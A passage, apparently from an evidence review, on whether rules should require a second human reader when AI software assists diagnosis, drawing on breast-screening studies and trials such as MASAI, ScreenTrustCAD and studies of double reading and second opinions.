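In this example, the software helps each clinician find more tumours, but a pair of clinicians using it misses more than a pair without it. This result depends on how much the clinicians relax when they see no mark. If they missed only half of the unmarked tumours, both clinicians would miss the tumour in 3.4 patients, fewer than two clinicians without AI. The example also leaves out false alarms. Still, it gives anyone drafting a second-reading rule a reason to hide the AI's output from the second clinician.

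Clinicians may not notice when their evidence overlaps with the AI's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists received AI predictions, extra information about the patient, or both. The AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight and partly because they treated the predictions and their own information as statistically independent. If the same ambiguous shadow looks like a tumour to both the radiologist and the software, a radiologist who treats the two readings as independent counts one piece of evidence twice. A second clinician who sees the same AI output could count it again, and the patient's file would then appear to contain several separate opinions.

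High agreement between radiologists and an AI does not show whether the AI influenced them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of blood clots in the lung, found that radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones. The radiologists could have deferred to the AI, or both could have read the same scans competently.

People who use the same software don't necessarily make the same errors. He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer with AI input during training, practice or both. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*. This may not hold for experienced clinicians who use the same tool every day for years.

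### The complementarity argument

In the last row of the table above, the AI paired with one unaided clinician had the fewest misses. The idea behind this pairing is complementarity, the subject of Chakradeo's 2025 paper *Human-AI complementarity in diagnostic radiology: The case of double reading*. Kocak's *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* uses the term for models that explain when radiologists and AI together can outperform either alone.

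Software and people may make different kinds of errors. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, quoted in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, imagines software that detects 95% of lung nodules when radiologists detect 90%. He says the software still shouldn't replace radiologists, because they will find some of the 5% that it misses. If their errors do differ, an AI and a clinician who read separately could catch more disease than two clinicians with similar training, and it would be better to add the AI than a second clinician.

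How much the radiologist adds in Langlotz's example depends heavily on *r*. The software misses 5 of every 100 nodules. If its errors were unrelated to the radiologist's (*r* = 0), the radiologist would find 4.5 of those 5. If *r* were 0.5, the radiologist would find about 1.2. Both readings use the same image, so both may miss a nodule hidden behind a rib. Developers also commonly train such systems on images that radiologists have labelled, so the software can learn to miss what radiologists miss.

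When a clinician and an AI make different errors, a second reading helps only if someone chooses correctly between their answers. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, the pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if the clinician corrects more AI errors than they wrongly overrule correct AI answers. The pair is more accurate than the clinician alone only if the AI corrects more of the clinician's errors than it introduces. Campagner and colleagues base their formal conditions on these two kinds of correction and apply them to seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which the AI is so much more accurate that people stop correcting it and the pair does no better than the software. They also found that a pair could outperform both of its members despite automation bias, as long as human and AI errors were sufficiently different.

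Some studies of second reading treat the first reader's misses as random, when they should be testing whether the second reader tends to miss the same things. Vutukuri and colleagues built software that looks for abnormalities a radiologist has missed on a chest X-ray. No public collection of real misses existed, so they took images that radiologists had marked and deleted one marking at random in about 30% of the abnormal cases. The software found 78% of the deleted abnormalities. But a radiologist had seen every one of them, and the random deletion ignored how hard each was to see. Real misses are more likely to be faint, and the software may miss faint abnormalities too, so it would probably find fewer than 78% of real misses.

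Studies with real readers found higher sensitivity with AI as the second reader, but also lower specificity or more recalls. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography*, ten readers worked in five pairs, with and without AI as the second reader. With the AI, sensitivity rose by 7.6% and specificity fell by 3.4%. A larger comparison, reported in Radiology Business' *AI as a second reader outperforms radiologists*, found that sensitivity rose by about 8.4%, but one reader plus AI recalled 2,112 mammograms, compared with 1,244 for two human readers.

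Neither result proves that the AI adds something a more cautious radiologist would not. A single radiologist could also find more cancers by recalling women on weaker suspicion, but would raise more false alarms. To rule this out, a study has to show that more disease is found at the same recall rate, or the same amount with fewer recalls. In the ten-reader study, agreement between the reader pairs also rose from 0.65 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers count this as an improvement, and for consistency between clinics it is. But it may also mean that a patient who took her images to another clinic with the same software would be less likely to get a different answer, even when the first answer was wrong.

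Results from one disease may not hold for another. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* compared pairs of human readers with pairs of one human and one AI on photographs of the back of the eye, settling disagreements the same way for both. Replacing a human with AI preserved reliability for diabetic eye disease and blocked retinal veins. For age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people, the results depended on which humans took part.

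Someone also has to review the disagreements. An AI system checked 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported and flagged so many discrepancies that the external radiologist's workload became a problem, according to the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*.

If an AI and a clinician complement each other only when they make different errors, it makes sense to have them read separately. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue for dividing the work between them, because radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". But a clinician who reads alone also loses the help of the AI's correct markings.

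A separate AI reading doesn't catch errors that the AI and the clinician both make. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues warn in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* of "false confirmation", where the AI's agreement strengthens a physician's mistaken belief. They discuss Kempt and Nagel's proposal to let AI give the second opinion unless its conclusion differs significantly from the physician's. Under that proposal, nobody would review a case in which the AI and the physician made the same error. A rule requiring a second human reading would send these cases to another clinician too. That clinician would help most if they knew neither the first diagnosis nor the AI's result, but would still miss many of the cases that are hard for everyone.

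Outside imaging, a second clinician can also avoid the first one's errors by collecting new evidence from the patient. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives some support for this, since radiologists performed better when they had extra information about the patient. That advantage shrinks if both doctors rely on the same AI summary of the medical record.

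## Does a second human reader improve diagnosis?

Researchers have studied second human readers for decades, mostly without AI. Some studies measure how often two clinicians disagree, which doesn't show who was right. Others compare both opinions with a biopsy, an operation or later events, which can show whether the second reading made diagnosis more accurate. Few follow patients long enough to show whether it improved their health. Breast screening has plenty of evidence on accuracy, but much of the evidence on other scans and on second opinions in the clinic is about disagreement.

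### How many cancers the second reader finds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of routine records from 33 English centres and 805,206 women. Screening found 7,055 cancers, and in 627 of these cases (8.9%) only the second reader had wanted to recall the woman. Second reading therefore found about one extra cancer for every 1,280 women. Studies cited by the European Commission found that a digital mammogram takes 33 to 48 seconds to read on average, so finding each extra cancer took roughly 12 to 17 hours of second reading, not counting arbitration.

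The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women. At least one of the two readers flagged 6.19%, but arbitrators cancelled about a third of these recalls, which brought the final rate down to 4.08%. With second readers and arbitration, the English centres found more cancers and recalled about 5,400 fewer women than they would have with first readers alone.

The true gain is probably a little smaller than 627 cancers. Arbitrators sometimes cancel the recall of a woman who does have cancer, and a service with only one reader would have recalled some of these women. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the blinded readings from the same English trial. At least one reader had flagged 3,931 women who were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round, but the original screen led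 to only 3,539 diagnoses. In the other 390 or so cases, an arbitrator or an assessment clinic may have wrongly cleared the woman, or the reader may have flagged something harmless before the tumour appeared.

A Dutch study found almost the same yield but the opposite effect on recalls. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist did not know the first's assessment. The second radiologist found 82 extra cancers, or one per 1,210 readings, raising detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. Recall rose from 3.0% to 3.6%, and 530 more women without cancer were sent for further tests.

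Every disagreement led to a recall, as in the Dutch study of blinding, so a second reader could only add recalls. In England, when a second reader disagreed with a recall, the case went to arbitration, which could spare a healthy woman extra tests.

Dutch services have since started to settle disagreements by rereading, discussion or a third reader, as van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*. In their 2019 data, the programme recalled 2.33% of women, only slightly more than the 2.26% that individual radiologists wanted to recall. Detection still rose from 5.8 cancers per 1,000 individual readings to 6.4 per 1,000 women after double reading.

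#### More than extra caution

The Dutch service would not have needed a second reader if one radiologist could have found as many extra cancers by recalling women on weaker suspicion. The study by van der Waal and colleagues roughly tests this. During routine screening, 21 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers used these ratings and later diagnoses to estimate that lowering the threshold enough to recall one more woman in every 100 would find only about 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 women.

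In the study by Coolen and colleagues, the second reader found 0.83 more cancers and added 6 recalls per 1,000 women. That is more than four times the gain expected from simply being more cautious and recalling the same number of extra women. The comparison is approximate because the studies come from different years and the radiologists started from different recall rates, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a second reader improves detection beyond the effect of recalling more women.

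All these figures use the first of two readers as a stand-in for a reader who works alone. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody would check their work. If they would take more care, the studies overstate the benefit of a second reader. They might also recall more women to protect themselves, in which case a second reader would prevent more needless tests than the figures suggest.

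#### Which readers and which images

How much a second reader helps depends heavily on that reader's skill. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight Dutch radiologists read 106,093 film mammograms in 28 different pairs. On average, one radiologist found 63.9% of the cancers and a pair found 68.6%. Individual radiologists found between 51.5% and 75.0%. Second readers found 37 extra cancers, or one per 2,870 readings, and two radiologists who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of them.

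The study found no relation between a radiologist's screening experience and the number of cancers they detected, though the group was small. A law that required only a minimum length of service might therefore do little to secure a good second reader. The study also supports using radiographers as readers, as England does. One radiologist and two radiographers together would have found 75.2% of the cancers, more than two radiologists did. They would also have recalled 1.96% of women, compared with 1.36% for the two radiologists, because in that scheme a flag from any reader counted.

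A rule could also exempt images that are easy to read. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, so von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) asked in *Screening mammography* whether one reader might be enough for women whose breasts are mostly fat. Across all 54,808 Danish women in their data, sensitivity was 65.6% for the first readers, 61.6% for the second readers, and 72.0% once the two had settled their disagreements.

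The pattern was similar for the least dense breasts, where sensitivity was 72.6% and 62.8% for the individual readers and 77.9% for both together. The gain over the first reader could be due to chance, but the gain over the second was too large for that. A service would also struggle to identify the easy images reliably. Each reader put about a third of the women in the least dense group, but they agreed on only 28% of all women.

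The table compares the four cohorts. The extra cancers are those that the first reader alone would have missed.

| Cohort | Cancers found per 1,000, first reader | Cancers found per 1,000, two readers | Recall, first reader | Recall, two readers | Second readings per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 8.0 | 8.8 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 1,280 |
| Netherlands, digital | 6.2 | 7.0 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 1,210 |
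| Netherlands, film | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2,870 |
| Denmark | 6.9 | 7.6 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 1,480 |

Older studies generally point to a smaller benefit. The European Commission's guideline panel pooled seven of them, most from the film era, and estimated that double reading finds 37 extra cancers per 100,000 screens. Ten panel members voted to call the benefits small, and nine voted to call them moderate. The panel also noted that double reading helps more when the readers are less experienced. A second reader could therefore be more useful for diagnoses that most doctors rarely see, provided the second doctor knows more than the first.

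Norwegian data may show an effect close to the 11.7% in the digital Dutch cohort. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, found that 23% of the cancers that screening detected among 487,118 women were flagged by only one of the two radiologists. This figure includes cancers that only the first reader flagged. If each reader accounted for about half, the second added around 11% or 12%.

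Better breast images have not reduced disagreement between readers. Tomosynthesis combines several X-rays into a layered picture of the breast, so overlapping tissue hides less. In the Oslo trial described in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, the two readers disagreed on 31% of the cancers found with tomosynthesis and 30% of those found with ordinary digital mammograms.

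#### The yield for a more common disease

The figure of one extra cancer per 1,280 readings applies only to screening, where very few people have the disease. If *p* is the share of patients who have the disease, *m* the share of these whom the first reader misses, and *c* the share of those misses that the second reading corrects, then one extra diagnosis takes

1 / (*p* × *m* × *c*)

second readings. In the Danish data, about 1.05% of the women had cancer, the first reader missed 34% of them, and double reading corrected 19% of these misses, which gives about 1,480 readings. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the disease and the readers performed equally well, one extra diagnosis would take about 80.

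Readers would probably perform better in such a clinic, because disease that causes symptoms is often easier to see. Patients with symptoms are also likely to come back if the first doctor finds nothing, so a missed diagnosis may delay their treatment by weeks rather than years. But even a delay of hours can be disastrous for some conditions, such as a stroke or a ruptured spleen.

### Does finding more cancers save lives?

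Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment that cannot benefit her. Cancers that only the second reader finds tend to look less dangerous, so overdiagnosis is a serious objection to counting them as a success.

In England, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ, meaning abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for the other invasive cancers. In the digital Dutch cohort, 59% of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that the first reader found. Even so, 20 of the 82 Dutch women whose cancer only the second reader found had a mastectomy.

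Sian Taylor-Phillips, the lead author of the English study, said the extra cancers might mean earlier detection of important disease or more overdiagnosis, Radiology Business reported. The tumours' size doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a dangerous tumour is also small if someone catches it early. Sensitivity doesn't either, because every cancer found counts as a success. The Danish researchers, for example, treated each cancer that a single reader missed as if it would have appeared before the next screen.

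Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, are a better test. If second readers found only tumours that would never cause symptoms, interval cancers would not become less common. The European Commission's panel pooled three studies from the film era and estimated 172 interval cancers per 100,000 screens with double reading, against 220 with single reading. This suggests that second readers find at least some tumours that would have made women ill. The size of the fall is doubtful, though, because it implies that double reading prevented 48 interval cancers by finding only 37 extra cancers. This mismatch is possible only because the two estimates come from different sets of studies.

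Norwegian consensus meetings were right about the great majority of women they cleared after a radiologist had raised a concern, but some of these women were later diagnosed with serious cancers. Martiniussen and colleagues found that 117 of the 30,242 women cleared after one or both radiologists had flagged them had an interval cancer within two years. The tumours had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% of those with a recorded result had spread to the lymph nodes.

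A second reader can prevent only some interval cancers. In Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram, both had cleared 81% of the women who later had an interval cancer. In *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (2020), by Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, panels of five radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms. The panels knew where the tumour had appeared, which makes it much easier to find, but they still judged that only 28% of the interval cancers had been obvious at the earlier screen, and they saw no trace of 39%.

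Tsuruda and colleagues also compared survival. Women whose interval cancer had been missed by radiologists were 1.31 times as likely to die during follow-up as women whose tumour had not yet been visible (plausible range 0.77 to 2.23). For cancers found at the next screen, the ratio was 1.10 (0.49 to 2.46). Only 124 of the 1,810 women died during a typical follow-up of about five and a half years, which may be too few deaths to reveal even a substantial effect of delay.

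A more basic problem with the comparison is that the researchers adjusted for tumour size at diagnosis, although growth is one of the main ways a delay could do harm. Survival was also similar without this adjustment, but the missed tumours were less aggressive on average. Among cancers found at the next screen, 14% of the missed ones were high-grade, against 30% of those that had not been visible earlier. Without the delay, women with missed tumours might therefore have lived longer than the other women.

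A trial that measured deaths would answer the question more directly, but the European Commission's panel found no estimate of how double reading affects deaths from breast cancer. Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose earlier treatment saved one in ten of the women whose cancer only the second reader found. One round of double reading would then prevent about 63 deaths in a group the size of the English cohort. Breast cancer kills about 0.5 in every 1,000 European women aged 50 to 69 each year, or about 4,000 in such a group over ten years. Two groups of that size would typically differ by about 90 deaths by chance alone, so even a trial of 1.6 million women could fail to detect the benefit. Repeated rounds of screening would make the benefit easier to detect, but would also make the trial longer and more expensive.

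The lack of mortality trials is therefore weak evidence against double reading. But without such trials, nobody can say how many lives a second reader saves, and a government that justified a second-reading rule by lives saved would be inferring that benefit from cancers found.

### Other scans

Outside screening, a radiologist's report may list several findings, and nobody routinely checks later whether each was right. Geijer and Geijer (2018) reviewed 46 studies of such reports in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review*, excluding screening and the checking of trainees' work. The rate of significant disagreement ranged from 0.4% to 22%, depending mostly on which patients and readers a study included.

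The lowest rate came from emergency head scans, where specialists in brain imaging reread 1,081 scans and found four clinically significant errors. At the other extreme, specialists at a children's hospital reread the scans of 773 children referred from elsewhere and had a major disagreement with the first report in 22% of cases. Many of these children probably had complicated illnesses, and the second readers knew more about children's scans than most of the first readers would have.

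Most disagreements between readers don't change the patient's care. A second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports on 512 abdominal and pelvic scans of injured patients, but doctors changed the care of only 2.3% of the patients. When a cancer centre reread 143 body scans from other hospitals, it found major disagreements in 17% and changed treatment in 3%. According to Geijer and Geijer, only these two studies came close to ordinary clinical double reading, where the second radiologist sees the first report before it becomes final. They are the best guide to how often a mandatory second reading would change patients' care, although neither shows whether the changes in treatment helped.

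The results also depend on which cases are reviewed. When Norwegian radiologists picked the scans they wanted a colleague to check, the second reader made clinically important changes to 14% of abdominal reports and 9% of chest reports. An American department selected 11,222 examinations at random for group review, and the group wanted to change only 2.7% of the reports. The departments differed in other ways, but a second-reading rule would cover routine cases too, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

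Studies that checked readings against a final diagnosis often found that a second reader reduced missed disease but increased false alarms. In one study of lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays, a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. Two radiologists who read independently had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 87%. Pairs who read together and agreed on an answer barely improved on a single reader, with a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 92%. In another study, a second reading of 186 bowel scans raised the number of cancers found from 11 to 12 and false positives from 5 to 10.

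#### More than two readers

Two experiments in the same review suggest that adding more readers can bring further gains. Wormanns and colleagues looked for small nodules on low-dose chest scans. One reader found 64% of them, two found 79% and three found 87%, so the third added about half as much as the second. The exact figures are unreliable because the 457 nodules came from only nine patients.

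In a 1978 experiment, Hessel and colleagues combined the independent readings of eight radiologists on 100 chest X-rays. The most effective method was to use a third reading whenever two readers disagreed, which cut errors by 37%. The third radiologist did not know what the disagreement was about, so could not just side with the more persuasive colleague. The method would be easy to copy today, because a hospital can send a digital image to a third radiologist without mentioning the disagreement.

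#### A second reader or a better first one

Specialists changed reports far more often than colleagues with similar training did. But in many of these studies, the researchers treated the specialist's opinion as the correct answer, so every disagreement counted as the first radiologist's mistake. A few studies had an independent final diagnosis for some patients. For those patients, the second opinion was more accurate 90% of the time at the children's hospital and 84% of the time in a study of brain and spine scans. The specialists were therefore more accurate, at least for patients whose diagnosis doctors eventually confirmed.

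Geijer and Geijer conclude that hospitals might do better to send each scan to the right specialist first than to have two generalists read it. This is a strong objection to requiring a second clinician of any kind, since such a rule would use up time that a specialist could spend on first readings. But specialists make mistakes too, and the review does not show how much a second specialist would add to the first. Where specialists are too scarce to read every scan, using them as second readers for selected types of scan could be a reasonable compromise.

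### Second opinions in the clinic

Second opinions in the clinic appear to change even more diagnoses, but the patients who seek them are not typical. According to *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, earlier studies across many specialties reported a new diagnosis in 2% to 60% of patients. In general internal medicine, the rate was about 10%. Patients mostly ask for another opinion because the first doctor couldn't explain their symptoms or the treatment didn't work. The second doctor may therefore be adding to an incomplete diagnosis instead of correcting a wrong one.

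There is more evidence on second opinions in cancer. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, reviewed 60 publications about patients who had sought a second opinion themselves. The reported rates of change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis were as high as 69%. Many of these changes were to treatment. In an American programme covering several specialties, second opinions changed the diagnosis of 14.8% of 6,791 patients and the treatment of 37.4%. Among the 588 patients with cancer or blood disorders, they changed 5.1% of diagnoses and 27.0% of treatments. The diagnosis figures are more relevant to AI-assisted diagnosis, because two doctors who agree on a diagnosis can still reasonably prefer different treatments.

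How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis also depends on who requests it. In a study of 684 men with prostate cancer, the second opinion changed the diagnosis in 41.4% of cases when a urologist had requested it and in 25.0% when the patient had. Urologists probably asked about the cases they found hardest. Patients who seek second opinions are more often young, well educated and insured, so their results may not hold for everyone a mandate would cover.

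A second opinion can also change a recommendation without improving it. In a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer, urologists recommended surgery to 71% at the first opinion and 91% at the second, and the increase included men with low-risk cancer. A German study of 164 women with breast or gynaecological cancer is more encouraging. About 35% of the first recommendations did not follow treatment guidelines, and the second opinion improved the planned care of 57% of the women. Guidelines provide an outside standard for judging the two doctors, though following them does not guarantee that a particular patient will do better.

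The clearest evidence of missed disease again comes from imaging. In an American study of 147 women who had sought a second opinion on breast scans, the second reader disagreed about 47% of the lesions. The first reader had missed 35% of the cancers diagnosed after the review. These women had some reason to want another opinion, so a second reader would find much less in an average group.

Second opinions may also leave out some disagreement. In Dutch interviews, cancer and blood specialists admitted that they avoided reporting small disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. A legal duty to review might make these easier to report, since nobody could take a compulsory review as personal criticism, but it might have the opposite effect if the same few colleagues had to review each other every week.

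Jahanzeb found little research on long-term outcomes, so it remains unclear whether patients who get a second opinion live longer. A second-reading rule would also apply to the many AI-assisted diagnoses that neither the doctor nor the patient doubts, so it would change a smaller share of diagnoses than voluntary second opinions do. But it could catch confident mistakes like those Kuijpers and colleagues found in specimens nobody had thought to send for review.

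## Is a second human reader still needed when AI also reads the images?

In English breast screening without AI, a second reader finds about one extra cancer for every 1,280 mammograms. If AI also reads the images, it may find some of those cancers, leaving fewer for the second reader to add. Whether to require a second reader therefore depends on how AI plus one human compares with AI plus two. The two big randomised trials, MASAI in Sweden and EDITH in the UK, instead compare AI plus fewer human readings with two humans working without AI.

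Three other studies come closer. In ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden, 2023), two radiologists and an AI system separately read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used the same arrangement in Germany. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed past cases from two London centres with Google's software in place of the second reader. The table shows how many people read each mammogram.

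| Study and group | Human readers at first | Who joins later |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, AI group | One for about 89% of women, two for about 11% | Colleagues, if a reader asks for a discussion |
| MASAI, control group | Two | Colleagues, if a reader asks for a discussion |
| ScreenTrustCAD, all women | Two, plus AI | A consensus discussion if either reader or the AI flags the case |
| Lehnen and colleagues, all women | Two, plus AI | Two readers and a programme director if either reader or the AI flags the case |
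| Warren and colleagues, AI arm | One, plus AI | Two arbitrators, for 11.6% of women |
| Warren and colleagues, human arm | Two | Two arbitrators, for 7.6% of women |
| EDITH, control group | Two | Arbitration if they disagree |
| EDITH, AI as second reader | One, plus AI | Arbitration if they disagree |
| EDITH, AI scores first | One for low scores, two for high scores | Arbitration of disagreements and of all very high scores |

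### One radiologist for most women in MASAI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software sent the mammograms it rated highest risk to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas on some images. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early analysis of 80,033 women, in which AI cut readings by 44.3%. The average fell from 2 readings per woman to about 1.11, so about one woman in nine had her mammogram read by two radiologists.

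In the early analysis, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.2% of women, compared with 5.1 per 1,000 and 2.0% without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which also include cancers that appeared after a clear screen.

| | AI group | Double reading |
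|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A, a usually slow-growing type | 43 | 59 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial that allowed AI-supported screening an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than that of double reading. To account for chance, the whole range of plausible values for the ratio of the two rates had to lie below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

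The result makes it unlikely that AI-supported screening misses many more cancers than double reading, but it doesn't establish that it misses fewer, since the range includes 1. In absolute terms, the range is from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, according to Zhang, so the same range there would mean between almost 1,500 fewer and almost 600 more interval cancers for each year of screening.

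The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret, because detecting cancers earlier and overdiagnosing them both raise it. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Two randomised groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional cancers must either be overdiagnosed or have counterparts in the control group that doctors will find later.

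In the early analysis, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ. Some would have become dangerous and others would not. Comparing the two groups at their next screen would help show how many such cancers were simply found later in the control group.

In MASAI's AI group, most scans were also read by one radiologist instead of two, but that radiologist had the software's score and, on some images, its marks. The software may have helped the radiologist find more cancers than a second radiologist would have. To separate the effect of adding AI from the effect of removing a reader, the trial would have needed a third group in which everyone had AI and two radiologists. The results support replacing most second readings with AI, but they cannot show how many more cancers would have been found by using both AI and a second radiologist. They also don't support abolishing second readers altogether,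 because two radiologists still read the scans of the women most likely to have cancer.

### What the second human adds once AI has read the image

ScreenTrustCAD offers a more direct measure, although both the study and its software are older. Two radiologists and the AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. The researchers could count how many cancers each combination of readers would have found in the same women, which avoids chance differences between randomised groups.

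Altobelli and colleagues report that two radiologists found 250 cancers, while AI with one radiologist found 261. Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) led with this comparison and said that AI was ready for use in screening. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in a more recent Dutch study, one reader with AI also found more cancers than two readers, regardless of breast density.

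But AI with two radiologists found the most cancers of any combination in ScreenTrustCAD, 269 compared with 261 for AI with one radiologist. The second radiologist added 8 cancers, one for every 6,950 extra readings. At 33 to 48 seconds per mammogram, finding each of these took roughly 64 to 93 hours of reading, compared with 12 to 17 hours in English screening without AI.

Eight cancers is a small count, and a study of this size could easily have found as few as 4 or as many as 15 by chance. The true yield might therefore be anywhere from one cancer per 16,000 readings to one per 3,500.

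In the German study, two radiologists from a group of ten read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's result. The AI and the two radiologists together found 115 cancers. The researchers estimated that the AI and one radiologist would have found about 110, so the second radiologist added about 5, or one per 3,100 mammograms. The second radiologist would also have sent 416 more cases to the consensus conference and led to 134 more recalls, about 129 of them of women without cancer.

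In this study, AI also reduced the benefit of a second radiologist by roughly 70%. Without AI, an average radiologist working alone found 88 of the 115 cancers and two radiologists found 105, so the second radiologist added 17. With AI, the same radiologist added about 5, mostly because the AI missed fewer cancers than a typical radiologist (13 against 27).

The London data give a third estimate. Screening had originally found 352 cancers among the 45,602 women whom Warren and colleagues analysed. The first reader, the AI or both had flagged 349 of these, which leaves 3 that only the second reader had flagged, or one per 15,200 readings. The yield may be so low partly because the software flagged women readily, leaving fewer cancers for the second reader alone to find. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 11.8% of the women without cancer, compared with 8.7% for the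 two human readers.

| Study | Cancers flagged by AI or one reader | Cancers flagged by AI or either of two readers | Second readings per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 261 | 269 | 6,950 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | About 110 | 115 | 3,100 |
| Warren and colleagues, cancers that screening originally found | 349 | 352 | 15,200 |

The three estimates differ fivefold, but each is well below the yield of a second reader without AI. If they held across the UK, universal second readings on top of AI would find about 140 to 680 extra cancers a year. Few of these readings would find an extra cancer, but the number of women affected would not be trivial, and some of the cancers would be overdiagnosed.

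In all three studies, the first readers worked without the AI's output, so the estimates apply to designs in which the human and the software read separately. They may not apply to MASAI's design, in which the software guided the radiologist. A radiologist who has seen a reassuring score may search less carefully, which would leave more for a second reader to find if that reader had not seen the score.

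Some researchers would go further and remove human readers from many cases. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone flagged 246 cancers, almost as many as the two radiologists, although humans still decided which of these women to recall. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal in which AI reads the scans first and only high-risk ones go to a radiologist. In a retrospective analysis of 30,724 examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A 70% cut from double reading leaves 0.6 readings per woman, so at least four women in ten would have no human reader.

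### Which cancers would go undetected

Missing five cancers matters more if they are dangerous, and the German study gives some reason to worry that they might be. The AI alone found 10 of the 115 cancers. One was in situ, and the other nine resembled luminal A. The AI missed 13 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type that some common breast cancer drugs cannot treat. Three of the four appeared as dense patches without the specks of calcium or distorted tissue that often accompany a tumour.

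A service that replaced a radiologist with this software might therefore find more slow-growing cancers but miss a few fast-growing ones. The AI found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often grow in a diffuse pattern that is hard to see, while an average radiologist found 7. Of 12 triple-negative cancers, the AI found 8 and the radiologist found 10, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

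MASAI's larger numbers are evidence to the contrary. If AI-supported screening regularly missed aggressive tumours, they should have appeared later as interval cancers, yet the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59. MASAI reported these counts without a statistical test. Both studies used the same software, apart from a minor version change. I would give MASAI more weight here because its count includes cancers that everyone missed at screening. The German study did not follow up for interval cancers, so its data exclude any tumour that both radiologists and the AI missed.

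Screening services can add AI to double reading to find more cancers without giving up a human reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two humans read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks visible. This arrangement would satisfy a rule requiring a second human reader for every woman.

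In the German results, adding AI in this way to double reading raised the number of cancers detected from 105 to 115, recalls from 689 to 838 and consensus discussions from 1,403 to 2,264. About 14 more healthy women had further tests for each additional cancer detected.

### When the second human arbitrates

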